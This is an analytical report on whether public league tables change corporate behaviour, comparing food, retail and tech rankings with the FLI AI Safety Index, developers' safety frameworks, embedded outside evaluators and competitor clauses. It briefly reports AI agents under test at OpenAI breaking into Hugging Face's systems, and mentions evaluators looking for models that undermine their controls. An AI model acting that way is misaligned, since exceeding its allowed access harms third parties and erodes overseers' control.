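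Oxfam never called for a boycott, because it expected one to hurt the farmers and workers it was trying to help. It negotiated with each company in private while its supporters took over 700,000 actions, such as signing petitions and posting messages to the companies. In September 2013, 33 investors with $1.4 trillion under management signed a public letter in support. *Oxfam's Behind the Brands Campaign to Change the Food and Beverage Industry* (Durr, 2023) also describes a mixture of consumer pressure, investor pressure and direct persuasion. The scorecard gave Oxfam, its supporters and the investors something specific to ask for, so it may have contributed more to the campaign than it would have achieved alone. A rater who copied only the scorecard should therefore expect something closer to the result for water.

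Some signs suggest that rivals responded to one another. Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Nestlé had promised "zero tolerance" of land grabs by March 2014, and Unilever and a sugar subsidiary of Associated British Foods had joined them by the end of 2015. Kellogg and General Mills, which had tied for second-last place, made their climate commitments in the same month. But Oxfam was pressing all these companies, so its campaign could have produced the same sequence without any rivalry. First place did matter to the winner, Unilever, whose chief executive called it "an honour to lead the rankings" (Polman 2016, *Unilever response*).

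### Social media platforms

GLAAD grades platforms on matters such as whether their rules protect LGBTQ users from hate speech, whether users can display their pronouns, and how much control users have over their data. OPB's *GLAAD gives social media giants poor grades over lack of protections* (2022) covered an edition with five platforms. GLAAD now grades six, but Meta owns three of them, so only four companies are competing.

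| Platform | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 67 | 56 | 56 |
| Instagram (Meta) | 58 | 45 | 41 |
| Facebook (Meta) | 58 | 45 | 40 |
| Threads (Meta) | Below 60 | 40 | 39 |
| YouTube (Google) | 58 | 41 | 30 |
| X | 41 | 30 | 29 |

*GLAAD changed its method between 2024 and 2025.*

In 2024, it still seemed that failing platforms might improve. Gay City News' *GLAAD report gives most social media platforms 'F' grade* reported that TikTok's score had risen from 57 to 67 in a year, and that even X, in last place, had risen from 33 to 41. TikTok's D+ was the highest grade GLAAD had given any platform, according to The Daily Dot. TikTok prohibited users from deliberately calling transgender people by their former names or the wrong gender, while Meta's platforms had no general ban on using former names. Under American law at the time, TikTok faced a ban unless its Chinese owner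 sold it, which may have given it an extra reason to look responsible.

In early 2025, Meta rewrote its rules to let users call LGBTQ people mentally ill, and ended its diversity programmes and its fact-checking in the United States. YouTube also took gender identity off the list of characteristics that its hate speech policy protects. The scores fell steeply that year, but The Boston Globe's *Major social media platforms fail to protect LGBTQ users* warned that the new method made them hard to compare with earlier ones. The warning matters because even TikTok lost 11 points, without reversing its policies as Meta and YouTube had.

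The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is safer because GLAAD itself published the changes. Five of the six platforms fell, and the average dropped from 43 to 39. YouTube fell by 11 points, which The Advocate (2026) attributes to the removal of gender identity. GLAAD's *2026 Social Media Safety Index* (2026) also cites the parent company's retreat from publishing staff diversity figures. GLAAD's president wrote that the organisation had expected low scores at the start but not "a steady and precipitous erosion".

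TikTok kept first place and increased its lead from 11 points to 15 without gaining a point. Its rivals had an obvious way to catch up, by restoring rules they had recently dropped. Strong competition for status would probably have pushed them to do so, but they loosened their rules further instead.

The reversals coincided with Donald Trump's return to the presidency and a wider retreat by American companies from diversity programmes. Platform executives could reasonably think the new government's opinion mattered more than GLAAD's. A high score may even have become an embarrassment with some audiences, as a reputation for generosity apparently was for the companies KLD praised in the early 1990s. There is no direct evidence that Meta or Google wanted a low grade, but neither company acted as if it was very worried about getting one.

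### Technology companies and users' rights

Ranking Digital Rights examines more than 300 aspects of company policy, covering governance, freedom of expression, and privacy. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary (2022) reports that "once again" none of the 14 companies passed in 2022. In 2025, the digital rights group Access Now noted that none scored above 50.

The developers that also appear in AI safety tables were near the top. Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* gives Microsoft 50%, Alphabet (Google's parent) 49%, and Meta 47%. So the best of the world's largest technology companies got about half the available marks.

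Most companies improved a little. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) compares 13 companies on the same indicators and shows that ten scored higher, including Alphabet and Meta, while X, Apple and the Russian company VK scored lower. But the gains were so small that the World Benchmarking Alliance (2025), which published the new edition, described the companies as stagnating.

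Microsoft took first place with the same 50% it had scored in 2022. X, which had held first place for years as Twitter, fell to seventh between one edition and the next. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) reports that X declined significantly more than any other company and connects this to its transformation from the publicly listed Twitter. Elon Musk, who also leads xAI, had bought the company and taken it private, and the prospect of losing first place evidently didn't persuade him to keep up its score.

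Improvement was weakest where it threatened the companies' income. None reached half the possible score on algorithms and targeted advertising, which Global Voices says drive their profits. Alphabet and Meta even became slightly less open about targeted advertising. The drug companies' reluctance over patents follows the same pattern.

Meta and Google gained in this table at about the time their platforms were losing points with GLAAD, which adapted its method from Ranking Digital Rights. Timing may explain some of the contrast, because the 2025 edition came out in April, only months after Meta's reversal, and may rest largely on older policies. The rest may be due to the table's breadth. It has more than 300 components, so a company can abandon one important protection and make up the points with small disclosures elsewhere. The FLI Index, which averages six domains, has the same weakness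 to a lesser degree.

The table had some outside support from Access Now, which writes to the companies about their results and urges them to do better. But letters from a campaign group put much less pressure on a company than hundreds of thousands of petitions and a coalition of investors.

### Where to put the pass mark

Whether everyone fails depends partly on where the rater sets the pass mark. Greenpeace passes a chain with 40 out of 100, while GLAAD gave an F for 58. If Oxfam had used Greenpeace's mark in 2013, Nestlé, Unilever and Coca-Cola would have passed at the start of its campaign. At the same mark, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook would have passed GLAAD's 2026 edition, and Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would have passed the 2025 table of Ranking Digital Rights. If Oxfam had instead required 60%, only Unilever and Nestlé would have passed in 2016, at the end of a successful campaign.

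These comparisons are only illustrative, because earning 40 points for seafood may not take the same amount of work as earning 40 for privacy. But they show that readers can learn little about how bad the companies are from a headline alone that all of them failed.

A low pass mark may change more companies' conduct because, as Huesmann's experiment suggests, more of them can reach it. Half the chains passed Greenpeace's mark within two years, and those that passed easily still had a higher line at 70 to aim for. But companies can advertise passing a low mark even when the pass means little. Unilever's 74% in 2016 is an average of 7.4 on Oxfam's ten-point themes, still short of the 8 that Oxfam calls good. With a pass mark of 40, Unilever would have appeared to have little left to do.

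However, the two technology tables would show little improvement even with a lower pass mark. The grocery chains' and food companies' scores rose substantially, while those of Microsoft and its peers barely changed and those of most platforms fell.

### After the campaign

Oxfam published its last full scorecard in April 2016. A programme to check on the companies' promises followed and ran until 2020, according to Oxfam America. In a 2013 evaluation commissioned by Oxfam, O'Neil and Goldschmid counted the companies' commitments among the most significant results of Oxfam's wider food campaign, but reported that people inside and outside the organisation were already worried about long-term follow-up (O'Neil and Goldschmid (2013), in *Oxfam's GROW Campaign Mid Point External Evaluation*).

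The worry was justified. *Shining a spotlight* (Fawcett and Zweben, 2021), a review of the promises for Oxfam five years after the scorecard ended, found that the companies had taken action at the global level, but that progress stalled on the way to particular countries and through supply chains. So the companies had not simply dropped their promises when the ranking stopped, but cocoa farmers may not have noticed a difference. Oxfam had also used indicators from the same scorecard to assess seven large agricultural traders that supply the companies (Oxfam).

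The grocery chains reversed some of their changes while Greenpeace was still ranking them. Target stopped selling farmed salmon in 2010 and brought it back in 2017. Wegmans reintroduced orange roughy and dropped from near the top to sixth. Despite these individual lapses, the general improvement lasted.

The platforms' reversals went much further because powerful people now wanted the old policies gone. Oxfam's and Greenpeace's gains never had to survive that kind of opposition, since hardly anyone in government was demanding that Coca-Cola tolerate land grabs or that Safeway sell more shark. The Trump administration did weaken ocean policy in 2018, but it was under no pressure to make supermarkets change what they stocked. The food companies' promises lasted, but that is weak evidence that an AI developer would keep a safety commitment if its government came to see it as an obstacle.

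### When one company ignores the table

In all four tables, some companies improved while others ignored their scores. Publix failed every edition until 2018 and declined to answer Greenpeace's survey even then, but 15 of the 20 chains had passed by 2011. Kellogg gained 21 points while Danone progressed slowly. In GLAAD's 2024 table, X came last and TikTok reached its highest score. In the table of users' rights, X fell furthest while ten of the other twelve companies rose slightly.

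X may have influenced its rivals in a different way. It loosened its rules well before Meta did and stayed in business, so Meta and YouTube may have concluded that they had little to fear from loosening theirs. This is speculation, and the change in American politics is a simpler explanation.

Most of the improvements did little to weaken the companies against their competitors. Few shoppers would leave a supermarket because it had stopped selling orange roughy, so the chain that dropped it had no reason to worry about losing customers to Publix. A rival that doesn't improve matters much more when improving means paying higher prices. When Oxfam challenged a senior food executive over whether dairy farmers could live on what the company paid them, the executive replied that if the company alone paid more, it would have less money for marketing and would end up "eventually losing to companies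 who aren't willing to pay higher prices". By 2016, Oxfam had yet to see any food company publicly commit to prices that would give farmers a living income.

When every company waits for another to act first, none does, and the scores barely show why. Ten low marks for the treatment of workers look the same whether the companies don't care or are all waiting for one another. AI developers could get stuck in the same way, each waiting for another to delay a model first.

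Oxfam suggested that companies could agree to move together on matters where they don't need to compete, so that slow rivals couldn't undercut the leaders. At the end of a campaign that had relied on persuasion and public pressure, it also concluded that "there is at times no substitute for government regulation".

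## The AI developers' scores over four editions

On average, AI developers' scores in the FLI Index rose over the first three editions and fell in the fourth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the top three places in every edition. The biggest recent changes were among lower-ranked developers, and most were declines. It is hard to say whether the table caused any of these changes, because the institute changed the index between editions and the companies were under other pressures too.

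The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (1st) | 2.64 (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (3rd) | 2.10 (2nd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) | −0.03 |
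| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (2nd) | 1.76 (3rd) | 2.08 (3rd) | 2.01 (3rd) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 0.65 (6th) | 1.06 (5th) | 1.10 (6th) | 1.32 (4th) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (4th) | 0.62 (6th) | 1.12 (5th) | 0.88 (5th) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (8th) | 0.87 (6th) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 0.75 (5th) | 1.23 (4th) | 1.17 (4th) | 0.65 (7th) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (7th) | 1.02 (7th) | 0.47 (8th) | −0.55 |
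| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (9th) | – |

*Scores run from 0 to 4.3. The first two editions call Z.ai by its earlier name, Zhipu AI.*

Six companies appear in all four editions. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63. Between the first edition and the latest, OpenAI gained 0.96 points, Meta 0.67, Anthropic 0.53 and Google DeepMind 0.46, while xAI and Z.ai lost points.

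The top grade was a C in the first edition and has been a C+ ever since. The published grades fit a rule of rounding down, under which a B- starts at 2.7. By that rule, Anthropic has missed a B- three times in a row, by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.04 points. In the last two editions, a grade one step higher in a single domain would have been enough. A company that cares about its grade should have a strong incentive to close such a small gap, yet Anthropic gained only 0.02 points in the year to July 2026. It may not have been trying for a B-, or it may have been unable to predict how the reviewers would mark its work.

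Grades for existential safety have hardly improved. The best was a D+ in both December 2024 and July 2026. In the July 2026 edition, one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

### Down since December, up since the previous July

Eight companies appeared in both of the latest editions. Seven of them scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025, and the average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Including Mistral, which was not in the December edition, would lower the July average to 1.27 without any change in the other companies' scores. xAI and DeepSeek together lost 1.07 points, about four-fifths of the net loss. The three leaders lost an average of 0.04 points.

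A comparison with July 2025 gives nearly the opposite result. Of the seven companies in both summer editions, six scored higher in July 2026 and xAI scored lower. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 in July 2025 to 1.02 in December, then fell to 0.47 in July 2026. So some of the weaker companies may have scored unusually well in December 2025, which would make their later fall look worse than it was.

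In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute warned that its method might count against Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. For the December edition, it gave reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation, and the two companies gained 0.50 and 0.65 points, the largest rises in that edition. The briefing may be one reason for those gains, but it can't explain the whole swing, because both companies' scores fell in July 2026 when reviewers still had it.

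Ranks and grades are even less reliable than scores here. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth place to sixth although its score fell, and Z.ai stayed fifth after losing 0.24 points. Axios reported that OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03 points. One passage of the institute's report still lists OpenAI's grade as C+.

### Fourth to eighth place

In December 2025, the five companies below the leaders had scores between 0.98 and 1.17. That range of 0.19 points is roughly what a company gains by improving one full letter in one domain. A single reviewer could have changed the order. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Meta a C instead of a D, Meta's overall score would have risen by

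1 / (4 × 6) = 0.04

which would have put it ahead of Z.ai.

Below the top three, the December places were also a poor guide to the next edition. The correlation between the December and July scores is 0.96 across all eight companies, mostly because of the wide gap between the three leaders and the rest, but only 0.14 among the other five. Five companies are too few for a reliable correlation, but there is no sign that coming fourth instead of eighth meant much. The changes in Meta's and xAI's scores are therefore more informative than Meta's rise from sixth to fourth or xAI's fall from fourth to seventh, because both scores changed by more than the gap between fourth and eighth place in December.

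The five companies' scores moved up or down by an average of 0.33 points, far more than the leaders' did. But a ranking is supposed to give companies in the middle a reason to improve, and only Meta improved while the other four got worse. If fourth to sixth place count as the middle, the companies there lost an average of 0.18 points, and the two below them lost 0.33.

The results don't fit well with the idea that companies compete for status at every rank, either. If they did, the weakest companies would try to leave the bottom, and the leader would improve when a rival came close. OpenAI cut Anthropic's lead from 0.54 points to 0.36 in December 2025, and Anthropic's score then fell by 0.01. This is weak evidence, because a 0.36-point lead still equals about two full letter grades in one domain, so Anthropic may have felt its lead was secure.

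### Changes in the index itself

The companies weren't the only things that changed between editions.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies that answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 2 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 5 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 5 |

*In December 2024, three more companies pointed the institute to public documents instead of answering its questions.*

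The largest distortion probably came between the first two editions, when the institute replaced its domain on transparency and communication with one on information sharing, and moved lobbying on safety laws into the governance domain. The leaders' grades for openness then jumped, from D+ to A- for Anthropic, D- to B for OpenAI, and D to B for Google DeepMind. Each domain is worth a sixth of the overall score, so the higher grades in this one added at least 0.33 points to each company's total. Anthropic's overall gain was 0.51 and OpenAI's was 0.78. Google DeepMind gained only 0.21, so its average in the other five domains fell.

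Some of that improvement was real, since OpenAI had declined to take part in the first survey and answered the second. But the definition of openness also changed, so we can't tell how much of the early rise in scores came from companies becoming more open. That makes the rise poor evidence that the table worked.

The index also rewards companies for cooperating with the institute. Two of the ten indicators under information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, full marks for the survey instead of none would add

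4.3 / (10 × 6) = 0.07

to the overall score. In December 2025, that would have brought Meta from sixth place level with xAI in fourth.

Meta answered the survey for the first time for the July 2026 edition, and was the only company whose score rose. Answering probably raised its score by more than 0.07, because the answers also gave reviewers evidence in other domains, such as details of its whistleblowing policy. xAI, which failed to return the survey for the first time, had the second-largest loss. Its score fell far more than a missing survey could explain by itself, and its grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance fell too.

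Changes to the panel could also have affected the scores. Two members left after December 2025 and one joined. If one of seven reviewers graded every company a full letter lower than a predecessor had, every score would fall by 0.14, which is nearly the average fall. But the leaders' scores fell by only 0.04. A panel that had become stricter about thin evidence would fit these results better, because it would mainly have lowered the scores of companies that publish little.

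Z.ai's grade for risk assessment fell from a D+ in December 2025 to an F seven months later, which accounts for more than half of the fall in its overall score. In December, reviewers had recognised Z.ai as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. The lower grade may mean that Z.ai did less or that the panel expected more.

Four reviewers (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) have served on all four panels. Individual grades are confidential, but the institute could easily settle part of this question by publishing the average change in grades among those four.

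### Isolating the effect of the table

Even a stable index would record improvements that the table didn't cause. All six companies in the first edition had already pledged, in the Seoul commitments of 2024, to develop safety frameworks, but only three had published one by the time it came out. Meta and xAI published theirs later, and their grades for safety frameworks rose from F to D+ by July 2025. They had made the promise before the table existed, though they may also have wanted a better grade. The Future of Life Institute itself links the latest new and revised frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States.

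The schedule also leaves companies little time to respond. The institute published one edition on 17 July 2025 and stopped collecting evidence for the next on 8 November. A company therefore had less than four months to act on its grade, which is long enough to publish a policy but hardly long enough to build a research team.

A better test would compare rated developers with similar unrated ones over the same period. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve developers for SaferAI, including Cohere, G42 and Microsoft, which the FLI Index has never covered. If the FLI Index works, the companies it covers should improve their frameworks faster than the others. But the institute mostly chooses companies with the most capable models, and those companies face more pressure from governments and journalists anyway. SaferAI also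 publishes scores for all twelve, so none of them is free from a table's influence.

The institute could get a cleaner comparison by scoring new companies privately for an edition or two before publishing their grades. It would then know whether they were already improving. Mistral's next score won't help much here, because regression to the mean alone would probably raise it.

The institute could make up for the small number of companies by comparing practices. Suppose it listed 45 practices that outsiders can observe, chose 30 at random to score publicly, and tracked the other 15 privately. With nine companies, it would have 405 combinations of company and practice to study. If companies adopted 12% of the practices they lacked on the public list and 5% of those they lacked on the private list, the seven-percentage-point difference would be an estimate of the table's effect.

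This estimate would be too high if companies shifted effort from unscored practices to scored ones, as Barankay's salespeople switched to other brands, because it would include that shift as well as any increase in effort. It would be too low if a company that improved one practice for the sake of its score also improved related unscored ones. Even so, this test would be far more informative than another year of overall scores.

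The existing reports already provide a small, uncontrolled test of whether companies act on their recommendations. In July 2025, the institute told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies. A year later, only Anthropic had done so. That is a modest result for a specific request that was fairly easy to meet, and Anthropic might have published its policy without being asked.

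### How far imitation could take them

If companies improve by copying one another, they can get only as far as the best practice that one of them already follows. To estimate this limit, Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

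They then worked out what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

peer ceiling = sum of (weight × best score on that criterion)

Suppose two companies are scored on two equally weighted criteria. One scores 60 and 10, and the other scores 20 and 50. Each averages 35, but a company that matched the better score on each criterion would average 55.

A framework that combined the best parts of the companies' existing frameworks would score 54%. That is three times the median and 20 points above the top score, Anthropic's, so even Anthropic could improve a good deal by copying companies that rank below it.

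This is hard to see in the FLI Index, which publishes grades only for whole domains. In December 2025 Anthropic had the best score in all six, so a company that matched the best developer in each domain would have scored 2.67, the same as Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI led on risk assessment, but it and Anthropic both had a C+ there, so the combined score could hardly have exceeded 2.7. At that level of detail, the leader has almost nothing to copy, and any other developer that copied the best in every domain would still score around the border between C+ and B-.

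How much a company could gain by copying depends on the kind of practice:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

*From Stelling and colleagues.*

Copying would help most with governance. Anthropic, for example, scored 75% on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Other industries have long had such executives, so an AI developer could appoint one without inventing anything.

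Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk is acceptable, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored close to zero for committing to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. Competition could therefore bring every company up to the level of the best and still leave them all without a usable limit on risk.

A company raises the ceiling by committing to something new, and lowers it by dropping a commitment that no rival has matched. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured their own risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could let standards fall across all the companies. They scored companies' promises, not their actions, so a company could reach 54% without becoming any safer.

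SaferAI and the FLI panel both rank Anthropic's framework first but disagree about how good it is. In December 2025 the panel, using indicators from SaferAI, gave it 2.65 out of 4.3, a C+. SaferAI gave it about a third of the available marks. The two raters expect different things of a good framework, as Greenpeace and GLAAD did when they set their pass marks.

### Testing the models

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker relies less on documents because it tests the models themselves. It also puts different companies first on different measures.

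Several first places could keep more companies competing. A developer with no hope of passing Anthropic overall might still lead on one kind of hazard, which in a contest model gives it a reason to try. But each company can advertise the measure it wins and ignore the others, which may make it harder for readers to tell which companies are doing badly.

Gray Swan's tests could be more useful as a check on the FLI Index, just as regulators' penalties were a check on what polluting firms reported. SaferAI's ratings are a weaker check because the FLI Index borrows SaferAI's indicators, and its first edition also used Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index as an indicator. If a developer's FLI grade rose and its models also became harder to misuse in Gray Swan's tests, we would have better reason to think that its safety had improved as well as its paperwork. A developer could still train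 its models to pass those tests, so Gray Swan would have to keep changing them.

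## What AI developers say and do about their grades and their rivals

AI developers seem to respond to one another more readily than to the FLI Index. In September 2026, Anthropic made a new commitment, and the same day OpenAI promised to match it. By contrast, most of the developers that the institute asked to publish a whistleblowing policy had not done so a year later. But developers also follow one another in relaxing their commitments, and by July 2026 four had weakened promises to stop developing a model if it became too dangerous.

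### Objection and silence

Nine companies received grades in July 2026, but the articles by Axios and the news agency AFP include a response from only one, Mistral, which came last. Neither article quotes Anthropic on coming first with a C+, which is harder to advertise than the top place that Novartis announced.

Mistral rejected the method, saying the framework didn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to the AFP report published by NDTV. Mistral also told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, because the businesses that use such models add their own safety controls.

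The objection has some force. One indicator asks whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once users have their own copy of the model. Mistral and the three Chinese companies all release open models, and all four finished in the bottom five. But a company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy however it distributes its models, and Mistral has published neither. Z.ai, which also releases open models, answered the survey and scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

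Mistral disputed its grade in public, so it probably cares what readers of the index think, but arguing with the rater takes less work than writing a safety framework. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

It's unclear why Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. They may worry more about their own government than about the institute's grades. The institute told its reviewers that Chinese regulators can fine a company up to 5% of its turnover or revoke its licence, and an American nonprofit has no comparable power. But Z.ai works under the same regulators and does answer the survey.

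xAI's silence is more surprising. It was one of only two companies to answer the first survey, and it answered the next two as well, so it knew what the institute wanted and stopped anyway. It may have lost interest in a table where it did badly. Or it may have had nobody to do the work, since the panel found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

In December 2025, Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta was the only one of the five American companies not to answer the institute's survey. Meta began answering with the 2026 survey, which the institute sent out on 20 April. The number of companies answering stayed at five because xAI stopped as Meta started, so the total doesn't show the growing participation that Tegmark takes as a sign that companies care. Meta had changed its leadership, and reviewers afterwards noticed a shift in its attitude to the risks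 of advanced AI. The new leaders may be a better explanation for Meta's answer than embarrassment at coming sixth.

### What changed after the institute asked

All five American developers in the index have published safety frameworks, and the other four companies have not. The institute wants every company to have one, so we wouldn't expect this split if its grades were the main reason companies publish them. The clearest case is Z.ai, which promised a framework at Seoul in 2024 and has been graded in all four editions but still hasn't published one.

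American law now helps to explain the split. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York both require developers to publish frameworks. But Meta and xAI published their first frameworks in February 2025, before SB 53 passed, so the law can't explain why they did. That was two months after the first FLI Index. It was also the month of the Paris summit, and the companies had promised at Seoul to publish by then. The deadline probably mattered more than the index, since it explains why both companies published in the same month.

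xAI's next step is better evidence for the index. Its first version was only a draft, and it published a fuller one in August 2025, about a month after the institute told it to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. However, European obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply that same month, and xAI had just agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, which sets out how to meet them. With two good explanations for one document, we can't tell how much the institute's request contributed.

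The case for the index is stronger on whistleblowing. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at all four companies that the Future of Life Institute asked to publish their policies, so the law alone can't explain why only Anthropic did. Tegmark told Kulp that Google had also become more open about its policy. But seven months later, the institute counted only Anthropic and OpenAI as having published theirs. Google DeepMind and Meta had given details in the survey or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The institute prints the survey answers, so it made public some information that might otherwise have stayed private.

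It is less clear that employees are any safer. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match their policies. They gave Meta's policy reasonable marks for quality but faulted Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

### Copying without a table

Developers were copying one another's safety practices before anybody ranked them. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, all before the first FLI Index.

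The frameworks that developers have published since then have a lot in common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists shared features in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such as a timetable for testing and conditions for halting development. Some of the similarity may come from outside pressure, because the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. But Anthropic had published its framework weeks before the summit, which gave the others something to copy.

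In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes one way this copying happens (Amodei, 2026). He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in it once a few candidates have done so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

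Amodei names no practice that spread this way, and the story supports his company's reason for existing. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rival employers about the practice's importance. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and losing one hurts a developer more than a D from a panel of academics does. If a low grade made researchers turn down job offers, a league table could put the same pressure on developers. It would work best on companies that recruit from the same pool, which probably describes the American leaders better than Mistral or DeepSeek.

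### Outside evaluators inside the company

The fastest case of one developer matching another's safety pledge came after an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

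Anthropic had made one specific public promise, so anyone could see whether OpenAI had matched it. An improvement in a score built from 37 indicators is much less visible. OpenAI also had a particular need to reassure people after the July attack, so we shouldn't expect developers to respond so quickly to every safety promise a rival makes.

The two companies have since interpreted the promise differently:

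| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced terms | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six METR employees with employee-like access, others with less | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | For METR, about the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Materials selected for each assessment |
| Main limits | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Narrow topics, restricted contact with employees |
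| Publication | METR can publish without approval and dispute redactions in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

*Anthropic's terms are from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI's are from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).*

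OpenAI's programme is a real step. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

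But the groups have less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

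Anthropic also restricts its evaluators. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Both developers choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more flexible.

OpenAI may have started its programme because of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence rather than Altman's pledge. Several developers signed the accord, a voluntary agreement to work with outside auditors or evaluators, in late September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its programme as a way of keeping the accord and didn't mention the pledge. OpenAI might still have hired the same four groups without Anthropic's example.

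A league table could be useful here. The two promises sounded the same in September, and both companies would get full marks on an indicator that only measured whether they had embedded evaluators. An indicator that graded the evaluators' access to employees and freedom to publish would show how far OpenAI still fell short, and OpenAI could close most of that gap without delaying a model.

### How one rival can lower the others' standards

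Anthropic's safety framework used to include an unconditional promise to pause if the company couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI had added a clause about competitors in April 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks and that Meta has also retreated from its own.

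In its simplest form, a competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards to the level of its least careful serious rival:

lowest permitted level = the lower of (own standard, weakest comparable rival's level)

Suppose four developers have standards of 8, 7, 6 and 2 out of 10, and the fourth doesn't care about safety. Without such clauses, the other three keep their standards, but with them, each may drop to 2. In the contest models, an indifferent firm drops out and the others can go on competing, but here its standard becomes the level to which all the others may fall.

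The drop can persist after its cause is gone. If the first three developers have dropped to 2 and the fourth then improves to 7, each of the three still has two rivals at 2. Their clauses therefore permit all three to stay there, and the first to improve loses an advantage.

Actual clauses are less crude. They allow a developer to relax its safeguards but don't require it to. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even a slight lead would meet that last condition, because a developer at 2.1 is still ahead of one at 2.

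The rival also has to be comparable, which usually means that its models are about as capable. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose companies for the 2026 index, so its lack of a safety framework would be a weak reason for Anthropic to relax. xAI could matter more if its models are close to the frontier, since the panel found that nothing in xAI's framework connects a dangerous test result to a release decision.

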